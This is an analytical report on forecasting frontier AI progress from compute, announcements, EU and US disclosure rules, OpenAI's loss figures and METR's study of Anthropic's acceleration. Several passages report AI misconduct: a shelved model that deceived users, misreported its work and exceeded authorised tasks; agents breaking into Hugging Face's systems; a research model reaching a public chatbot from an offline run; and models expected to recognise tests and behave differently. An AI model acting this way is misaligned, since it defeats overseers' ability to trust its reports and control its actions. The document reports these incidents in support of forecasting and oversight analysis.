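The main objection to forecasting from compute is that, if developers keep finding better methods, a model's ability depends on effective compute, and outsiders can estimate only the physical part. Epoch AI reports existing estimates that better methods multiply the effective compute from a given amount of physical compute by 1.8 to 5.3 each year, or by 2.4 to 12 over eighteen months. A forecaster who knew a developer's future physical training compute exactly would therefore still be uncertain about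 its effective compute by a factor of five. These estimates also describe average progress over many years, while a single change like the one behind GPT-5 can multiply effective compute by ten in a few months.

Defenders of compute forecasts reply that developers need compute to find better methods. Developers have to test an idea at several sizes before risking a large run on it, and most ideas fail. OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research budget on something other than final runs, which is consistent with this argument. GPT-5 is too, if Epoch AI is right that a shortage of compute for experiments was one reason OpenAI did not apply its new RL methods to a larger model.

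Evidence from smaller developers partly supports the reply. MiniMax and Z.ai spent several times as much on other research compute as on final runs, even though a company that copies others should be able to skip most of the experiments. Epoch AI concludes that learning from competitors does not remove the cost of experiments, and adds that a company that copies a method still needs months to train a model with it. But in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that openly available models lagged the best closed ones by only four months, although many of their developers have far less compute than OpenAI or Google. Some of these developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to use as training data.

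The current abilities of the leading models are therefore probably a better guide to a follower's next release than the follower's own chips. For a leader, the reply suggests watching total research compute instead of the size of the final run. This can show that a developer is able to test more ideas than it could last year, but not whether a given idea will work or how soon the developer will use it in a model.

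## Announced plans and legal notifications

AI developers announce data centres, describe models still in training, give release dates and set targets for what their AI will be able to do. Outsiders can use this information alongside evidence about chips and spending. The people making these statements know more than any outside analyst, but they also want to impress investors, customers and rivals. Some statements bind a developer far more than others, since a company may owe a great deal of money if it breaks a lease but nothing if it misses a capability target.

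### Capacity to be built

In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre programme with the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank that aimed for 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports OpenAI's claim that it reached the goal several years early. But three of the ten gigawatts came from contracts signed in the previous 90 days, which is too short a time to build that much, so the total must include capacity that suppliers have only promised. OpenAI's working capacity was about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and had roughly tripled each year since 2023. If it keeps tripling each year, it will pass 10 gigawatts in mid-2027.

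OpenAI has reasons to announce computing capacity early and to give high figures for it. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reports the OpenAI president's suggestion that the developer with the most compute will win if all the leading companies' models keep improving at a similar pace. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, much of it for infrastructure, and investors and suppliers are more likely to commit to a company they expect to lead. Some announcements don't involve a contract. In September 2025 OpenAI and Nvidia signed a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of systems using Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips, and such letters usually leave both sides free to withdraw.

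Permits and building work are harder to exaggerate than announced plans. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes how the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, appeared in public records months before the announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) covers what happened later.

| Date | Event at Abilene |
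|---|---|
| August 2024 | Crusoe, the company building the site, applies to build a 360-megawatt gas power plant; Texas approves it six days later |
| December 2024 | Crusoe orders 10 gas turbines |
| January 2025 | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate |
| June 2025 | Crusoe orders 19 more turbines |
| September 2025 | The first two of eight buildings begin work |
| March 2026 | OpenAI and Oracle drop a plan to expand the site from 1.2 gigawatts towards 2; the other six buildings are due by mid-2026 |

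Tom's Hardware found that the dropped expansion at Abilene did not affect the original eight buildings, although LeMagIT's *IA américaine : Stargate abandonne son premier datacenter* reported that OpenAI and Oracle were abandoning the whole site. Financing talks had failed, and a winter storm had damaged relations with Crusoe by knocking out the cooling in several buildings. Power for the extra buildings was also about a year away, by which time Rubin chips would be on sale and the planned chips would be a generation old. OpenAI said it had put the additional capacity elsewhere. A forecaster who cut OpenAI's expected compute on this news would probably have made the forecast worse. OpenAI did pause a British project over energy costs and drop one in Norway.

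Permits can also reveal a bottleneck that satellite images miss. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, was well into construction in October 2026, but its power supplier had a permit for only 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the state approved 2,582 megawatts in November. Texas had just ended a two-month halt on such permits, and its governor-elect had promised another halt.

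The largest announcements mostly concern years beyond an eighteen-month forecast. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that one site will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s in the last quarter of 2028, about three times Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI at the end of 2025. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI leased the campus in August 2026. It is as large as the original Stargate goal and will take years to fill.

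xAI has a record of building quickly and announcing even more. By its own account, it built the first stage of Colossus 1 in 122 days. In January 2026 Elon Musk said that the company's second site, Colossus 2, was already the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. In September Epoch AI ranked it as the largest AI data centre in operation, but put it at about 946 megawatts. Anthropic, meanwhile, had agreed to rent Colossus 1. An announced site can therefore come into use roughly as planned and end up training another company's models.

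### Models in training

A developer can describe an unfinished model without committing to anything, and doing so can discourage customers from switching to a rival that has just released a better one. Outsiders can check the description only after the model is released, and only if they know which product it became.

In April 2025, Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models and described a larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still training. Meta published benchmark scores for Behemoth and said it beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release from early summer to autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta did not release Behemoth that year, and its next flagship, in April 2026, came from a new family called Muse. The early scores were evidence of Behemoth's capabilities,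 but a forecaster would have been wrong to infer from them what Meta would soon release.

Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 but continued to update its smaller Flash models. At the end of September it announced Gemini 4 Argon, which was at first available only to a restricted group of users. A forecast that Gemini 3.5 Pro would be released would have been wrong, even though Google's best model had improved. Forecasting a developer's best score by a given date avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on model names.

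OpenAI's advance description of a model it called "Spud" was vaguer than Meta's. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* quotes Brockman as calling it "a new pre-train" that would follow instructions better and solve "much harder problems". He also spoke of "big model smell", users' impression that a larger model understands them more readily. These claims did not include a target score.

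The words "new pre-train" are still useful because they mean that OpenAI had trained a new base model. A forecaster could therefore expect gains in areas that depend on pretraining, such as general knowledge, as well as in those that more RL would improve. Big Technology also asks whether calling a model too dangerous to release, as Anthropic had just done with Claude Mythos Preview, has become a way to advertise its power or to hide a shortage of compute to serve it.

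### Release dates and training pauses

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September, although the model had improved on its predecessor in some respects. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model deceived users more often than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform.

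The model's greater ability may have contributed to the delay. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had been trying to stop its models from giving up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A forecaster who correctly predicted that GPT-6.1 Astra would be better at long tasks could still have got the release date wrong, partly because of that improvement.

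OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If it counts as the replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra, the public waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI intended to keep the base model and train it further with reinforcement learning.

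OpenAI also paused training twice that summer and autumn after security incidents. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later put a two-week pause on the RL that prepares its latest models for release, and did not start its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Then, on 20 September, a research model that was supposed to train offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training for all its most capable models. The research model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the second pause and the shelved release had separate causes, although they became public within days of each other.

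OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, outsiders could not have known that the pause, which lasted at most eleven days, was over. If the two pauses had stopped all progress at OpenAI for about 25 days, they would have set it back by around one ECI point at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The news would therefore have justified only a small change to an eighteen-month forecast of ability, but a larger one to a forecast of the next release date.

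Governments can also change what the public can use. In 2026 the US government abruptly shut down Anthropic's Fable 5. Mike Krieger, head of Anthropic's Labs group, said at Big Technology's summit that he wasn't sure what would happen to it. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, in September.

Developers hold back finished models, so public releases are a poor measure of what a developer has. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra in-house from late September to mid-November, while its customers used GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had three finished but unreleased models in early November. If capabilities rise by 14 ECI points a year, a company that holds each new model back for two months has a best model about 2 points above its best public one. If time horizons double every 4.2 months, that model's time horizon is about 40% longer. Trend lines fitted to release dates include this lag, so they are suitable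 for forecasting public releases but underestimate what the developer will have. The lag also changes over time, so a run of delayed releases can look like slower progress in training.

### Capability targets

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He conceded that it might fail completely. Such targets can attract staff and investors, and missing them does the company little harm, but they may also lead it to direct compute and researchers towards meeting them.

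OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first target. It defined an intern as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On agent tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successful attempts still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI chose the definition and ran the measurements itself, so the announcement is good evidence of steady progress towards an internal goal but much weaker evidence that an outsider would call the system an intern.

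The second target falls eighteen months later. If "a few days" means 24 hours of skilled work, and task length doubles every 4.2 months, AI systems would be able to complete tasks of about 470 hours, or twelve working weeks, by March 2028. The target is therefore plausible if an automated researcher only has to complete three-month projects with some help. It is much more ambitious if the system has to choose its own questions, which OpenAI says people still do. Forecasters can't score the prediction fairly until someone specifies the projects, the amount of human help allowed and who will judge the results. Warnings about particular risks can be easier to check. For example, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out a critical level of cyber ability in GPT-6 Astra.

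### What developers hire for

Developers unintentionally reveal some of their plans in job postings. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) covers the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had risen from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research jobs made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

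The job postings most useful for forecasting capabilities concern training data. Anthropic was hiring people to build RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, including very realistic ones for long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers for RL that uses self-play and simulators. xAI had 27 openings for people to label or produce data, work that its competitors tend to outsource. Models often improve fastest at skills their developers work hard to teach, as they did in mathematics, so these postings suggest that models were likely to improve at long agent tasks over the following year, though not by how much.

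Postings also show how developers plan to get compute. OpenAI had 21 openings for its own chip project, about 3% of the total, while Anthropic had none and was hiring staff to negotiate for and oversee data centres built by others. Other postings point to new products. OpenAI had 15 openings for a portable device, apparently with a camera, and seven for robotics, while DeepMind had nine for robotics. Epoch AI later reviewed more than 1,600 postings at six Chinese companies and found that the companies still relied on Nvidia chips while exploring domestic ones.

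One job posting can lead to ten hires or none, and 20 openings may mean a growing team or one that doesn't exist yet. Denain and Hutcheson find postings less informative about existing products than about new ones, because it is hard to tell whether a new hire will extend an old feature or build something new. Still, product plans reflect what a company expects its models to be able to do. Krieger said that his team at Anthropic designs products for abilities likely to emerge in six months.

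### The European duty to notify

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose some large training runs early. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 52* of the Act, the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will.

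The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining starts. Because developers allocate compute before a large run begins, the Commission expects them to know in advance whether the model will exceed the notification threshold. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission; otherwise, it must keep tracking its compute in case the total rises. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

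The developer can estimate compute from its chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and the running time, or with the 6ND formula. In its best judgement, the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. The notice gives the total to two significant figures and explains how the developer calculated it. The guidelines also explain what to count:

| Count | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other training that changes the parameters | Evaluations and safety testing |
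| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model whose outputs this one learns from |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |

If a developer notifies the Commission of 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP with a 30% margin of error, the true figure lies between 2.8 and 5.2 × 10^26. That range spans less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of seven for an outside estimate based on chips. If all of that compute went into pretraining, with parameters and tokens in balance, the 30% margin would change the loss predicted by the refitted Chinchilla formula by only about 0.003. If pretraining took 90 days and post-training and testing took another two months, the Commission could also learn of the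 model nearly five months before release, which would give it time to prepare.

A regulator would know much less about the model's abilities, because the notice gives only the total compute. A run with 5% of its compute in RL and a run with 50% can have the same total and produce models with very different skills in mathematics and coding. The total also leaves out the compute spent on exploratory experiments, through which developers find better methods. And the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pretraining as part of the same model's life, so a developer that adds a large amount of RL to a model it has already notified doesn't have to notify the Commission of a new one. To anticipate another o1, a regulator would need the split between pretraining and RL compute, and updates when it changes.

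Developers may give the Commission a forecast of a model's abilities, but only if they contest its classification by arguing that the model, despite crossing the threshold, will not match the most advanced ones. In its guidelines, the Commission asks these developers for actual or forecast benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses, and strongly advises them to add details such as the number of parameters, training techniques and expected use of tools. The developer of the strongest model is unlikely to win that argument, so these forecasts will mostly concern models behind the frontier.

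The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers must also keep technical documentation on a model's design, training process, data and compute, and give it to the Commission on request. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026 and that it sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The public will see far less than the Commission, which must publish a list of models with systemic risk but must protect trade secrets when doing so.

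The duties also depend on a model reaching the EU market. The Commission treats a model that a company uses only internally as on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others. But the Act's definition excludes models used purely for research before they reach the market, and a developer could argue that a model it withholds falls under this exclusion.

### American state laws

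California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also report serious safety incidents and regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Those summaries could alert the state to a dangerous model before its release. But the law doesn't require developers to tell the state about a planned training run or estimate its compute.

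New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules on safety frameworks and incidents. It also requires developers to register, but it doesn't require advance notice of training runs either. President Biden's 2023 executive order did require companies to report planned runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A threshold of 10^26 may also miss important models. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, so California's requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to them, however capable they were.

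## What developers' internal records show

A developer knows its own compute and plans, which outsiders have to estimate. It also has the losses and test scores of models that nobody outside has seen. Some of this evidence became public in November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its pretrained models going back to GPT-3.5 and METR reported on its eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic.

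### Loss and ability at OpenAI

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the loss figures in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures loss on a held-out snapshot of its own code. The snapshot stays the same, so the company can compare models it trained years apart. Pachocki chose code because OpenAI relies on this measurement most when it judges its pretraining. The series starts with GPT-3.5, and he considers code a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training text.

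The table converts his losses into perplexities.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
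| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Even a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 matters over a long passage, because its effect multiplies with each token. A model at 0.76 is about 100 times as likely as a model at 0.99 to write a typical 20-token stretch of the code exactly as OpenAI's programmers wrote it.

The loss fell unevenly. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss on OpenAI's chart, although nearly three years separate them. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception, with a loss close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. This fits Epoch AI's inference that GPT-5 came from a smaller training run than GPT-4.5. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was far lower by GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal OpenAI model has an even lower loss.

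Abilities grew a great deal while the loss was flat. The highest ECI rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, largely because of post-training and the longer reasoning that OpenAI introduced with o1. A forecaster with only OpenAI's private loss figures would have expected very little progress in those years.

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed, as the loss fell steeply but the top ECI kept rising at about its earlier rate. Epoch AI dates the last acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, in the middle of the flat stretch. Gains from the new reasoning methods may have slowed just as gains from pretraining picked up, leaving the overall rate of improvement about the same. Or the ECI may miss some of the recent gains because the best models score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks. The published figures aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

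Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

### Pachocki's forecast for the next drop in loss

Pachocki extrapolates from recent progress and expects the next transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He can't name these abilities, and he says OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

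His main precedent is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which solved one after another. He thinks deep learning research could change just as suddenly, with a rush of advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

The forecast is hard to test because it doesn't include a date or a list of the new abilities. New abilities appear every year, so almost any outcome in that range of losses would count as a success. thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi also doubts that the drop in loss caused the breakthrough in mathematics. OpenAI's models were improving in many ways at once, so loss and mathematical ability would be correlated even if better post-training caused most of the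 improvement in mathematics. OpenAI could investigate this by giving two base models with different losses the same post-training and testing them on the same problems.

Pachocki also expects that developers' current main methods for auditing a model's alignment will become less effective, and that models will get better at recognising when someone is testing or training them. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which would make its score a poorer guide to what it does elsewhere.

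The date when OpenAI will reach a loss of 0.69 depends heavily on the floor, which nobody knows for this code. A projection could assume that the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to effective compute to the power −0.18, as the refitted Chinchilla constants roughly imply. It could also assume that effective compute grows between 9-fold and 26-fold a year, based on multiplying Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth in the largest runs by its range for better methods.

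| Assumed floor | Share of the remaining loss removed between 0.76 and 0.69 | Extra effective compute needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 27% | about 6 times | 6 to 10 months |
| 0.65 | 64% | about 280 times | 21 to 31 months |

The exponent comes from older models trained on ordinary text, so the times are only illustrative. But switching between two plausible floors can move the time when models reach the same loss from well inside an eighteen-month forecast to outside it. Pachocki warns that measured progress will slow as models approach the floor, while each small gain will correspond to a larger increase in intelligence.

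### How far the loss figures can be trusted

Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses in his measure: the floor is unknown, developers test on different text and train on different data, loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and it misses advances outside pretraining, above all reasoning.

Critics have added the tokenizer to this list. OpenAI used one called cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a newer one, o200k, from GPT-4o onwards. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many distinct tokens, so it can usually cover the same text with fewer, longer ones. This raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well:

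| | Shorter tokens | Longer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the text | 1,000 bytes | 1,000 bytes |
| Number of tokens | 300 | 270 |
| Total loss over the text | 270 | 270 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bits per byte | 0.39 | 0.39 |

If OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for the change of tokenizer, it makes the models since GPT-4o look worse than they are compared with GPT-4. That would explain some of the apparent standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The fall since GPT-5.3 would still be real as long as those models share a tokenizer.

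Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and compute, worries more broadly that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. A small test set also makes the results more sensitive to luck in the training data. If newer models' training data happened to include more code resembling OpenAI's, their loss would fall faster on this test than on code in general.

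Developers can compare their models if they agree to use the same test. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset. OpenAI had given permission for the test, and both companies use the same tokenizer, so their figures are directly comparable. He said the model was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

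This is better evidence about Microsoft's pretraining than an outside estimate of its compute, but it doesn't show that a product built on MAI-2 Base will match GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' training data and post-training probably differ. Suleyman noted that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set was a special case. For wider comparisons, he suggested new test sets and bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the text's length in bytes and so doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text.

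Some researchers called on Anthropic to publish its own losses. thezvi thought the company might have to wait until 14 December, when legal restrictions on its public statements after its stock market listing were due to end. Anthropic published loss curves that December, as 机器之心 reported.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit for loss and not to cross it until they can monitor their models much better. Developers can forecast final loss before a run begins, so they could tell whether a planned model would cross the limit. But a model could stay within the limit while RL made it far more capable.

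### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

Outsiders can only estimate much of the data that Anthropic shared with METR. METR's summary, which thezvi quotes, lists metrics on pretraining, RL and compute, the scores of unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's efficiency gains, records of how much code staff produced, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR judged that the two Anthropic employees who worked with it most closely were the company's best-informed researchers on measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive to share.

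METR also had access to Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's metrics. Comparing them with the model's eventual results would show directly how well a developer can predict its next model. But Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data, so outsiders can't use or score the forecasts. Anthropic could still publish them once the model is released.

### Anthropic's faster rate of progress

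METR's central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

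If the old pace had been 10 points a year, these rates would give the following gains over eighteen months:

| Pace relative to the old one | Gain over 18 months |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no acceleration) | 15 points |
| 1.5 (lower end of the interval) | 22.5 points |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 28.5 points |
| 2.8 (upper end) | 42 points |

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for this lower figure. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation would favor a lower estimate for Anthropic, while the second would mean that benchmark scores make its competitors'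 models look better than they are.

METR based its overall judgement on more than the AECI. Most of the staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

Estimates based on less information were lower. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and at 1.7 in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure exceeds 1.7 because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

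### Acceleration or a single jump

Those unreleased models matter because a single large improvement can look like a faster trend. Suppose a developer that normally gains 10 points a year gains an extra 9 at once from a new model. It ends the year 19 points higher, as it would if it were progressing 1.9 times as fast. The following year, it gains 10 points if the improvement was a one-time jump and 19 if the faster pace continues.

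Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for a jump. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post about the model, suggested that a developer gets a one-time AECI gain when it first trains a model of a much larger size class. The commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview was announced, still followed Anthropic's earlier trend. On this view, Anthropic added a larger class of model but did not start improving its other models any faster.

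thezvi concedes that the public models alone could support the idea of a jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. But the unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, don't fit it, because they continued to improve faster than the old trend. This is good evidence against a single jump, though it comes from only a few models over a few months, and Anthropic both built them and supplied their scores.

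Epoch AI's estimate of about 14 ECI points a year, from data up to September 2026, shows no comparable acceleration, but it covers only models that outsiders can test. If Anthropic releases its internal models and METR is right, the top public score should start rising faster than 14 points a year in 2027. If the rate stays near 14, either the acceleration was temporary or the AECI exaggerated it.

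### Compute, AI assistance and bottlenecks

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If compute grew at its usual rate and still contributed as much as before, something else roughly doubled the pace. A forecaster who knew Anthropic's training compute exactly would have predicted progress at about the old rate.

The acceleration surprised METR for a related reason. In its report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR explains that research gets harder as the easier improvements run out, and that progress depends on growing compute. Much faster progress would therefore probably require a large increase in some other input. METR thinks this input is mainly AI and attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to it, but stresses that this number is very uncertain and that other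 causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Some of the evidence on AI's contribution is weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave the polls very little weight because people answered them quickly and individual productivity is not the same as company-wide progress. For example, if AI made half of Anthropic's research work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would take 54% of the original time, a speedup of about 1.85.

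Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting human researchers, not from AI working on its own. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish said METR had concluded AI couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

A forecast for the next year also depends on what might slow Anthropic down. METR looked for limits on new algorithmic ideas, data, and compute for training and experiments. It saw no evidence that any of these would prevent further progress over the following twelve months. METR isn't confident in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers can't check the finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

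METR also says its estimate of the acceleration could be too high, because the AECI consists mainly of tasks with easily checked answers or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. The estimate could instead be too low, because some growth rates have risen again recently or because the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

McCandlish has defended the redactions, arguing that disclosing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. They also withhold the information a forecaster most needs, because a speedup that came from a few large discoveries may fade, while one that came from AI doing more of the research could continue or grow.

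### Forecasts inside safety policies

Developers' safety policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities and the protections a model needs once it reaches one. Some policies also call for a judgement on unfinished models. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full round of tests when a model's advance over the last one tested was equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of post-training improvements. At the growth rates assumed above, a fourfold increase takes about five to eight months. Testers also had to forecast informally whether more training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next round.

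Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that its models are safe enough. In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

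Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and poorly framed, with answer options that were too coarse, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR objected that the report overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR later found such a speedup at Anthropic.

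METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests had found that the model couldn't do research and development in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of them. Evidence from public use can confirm a forecast but comes too late to help a developer decide what to do with an unfinished model. METR therefore recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of progress. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability.

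Anthropic's August report used indicators of this kind, but its public and private versions gave different impressions. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

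The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, and it matters only because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. METR's October estimates don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times what it was. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speedup, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.6. METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless concluded, from reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

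### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for dangerous abilities. The 2025 version requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. OpenAI therefore has to judge, while it is still developing a model, whether that model might become Critical.

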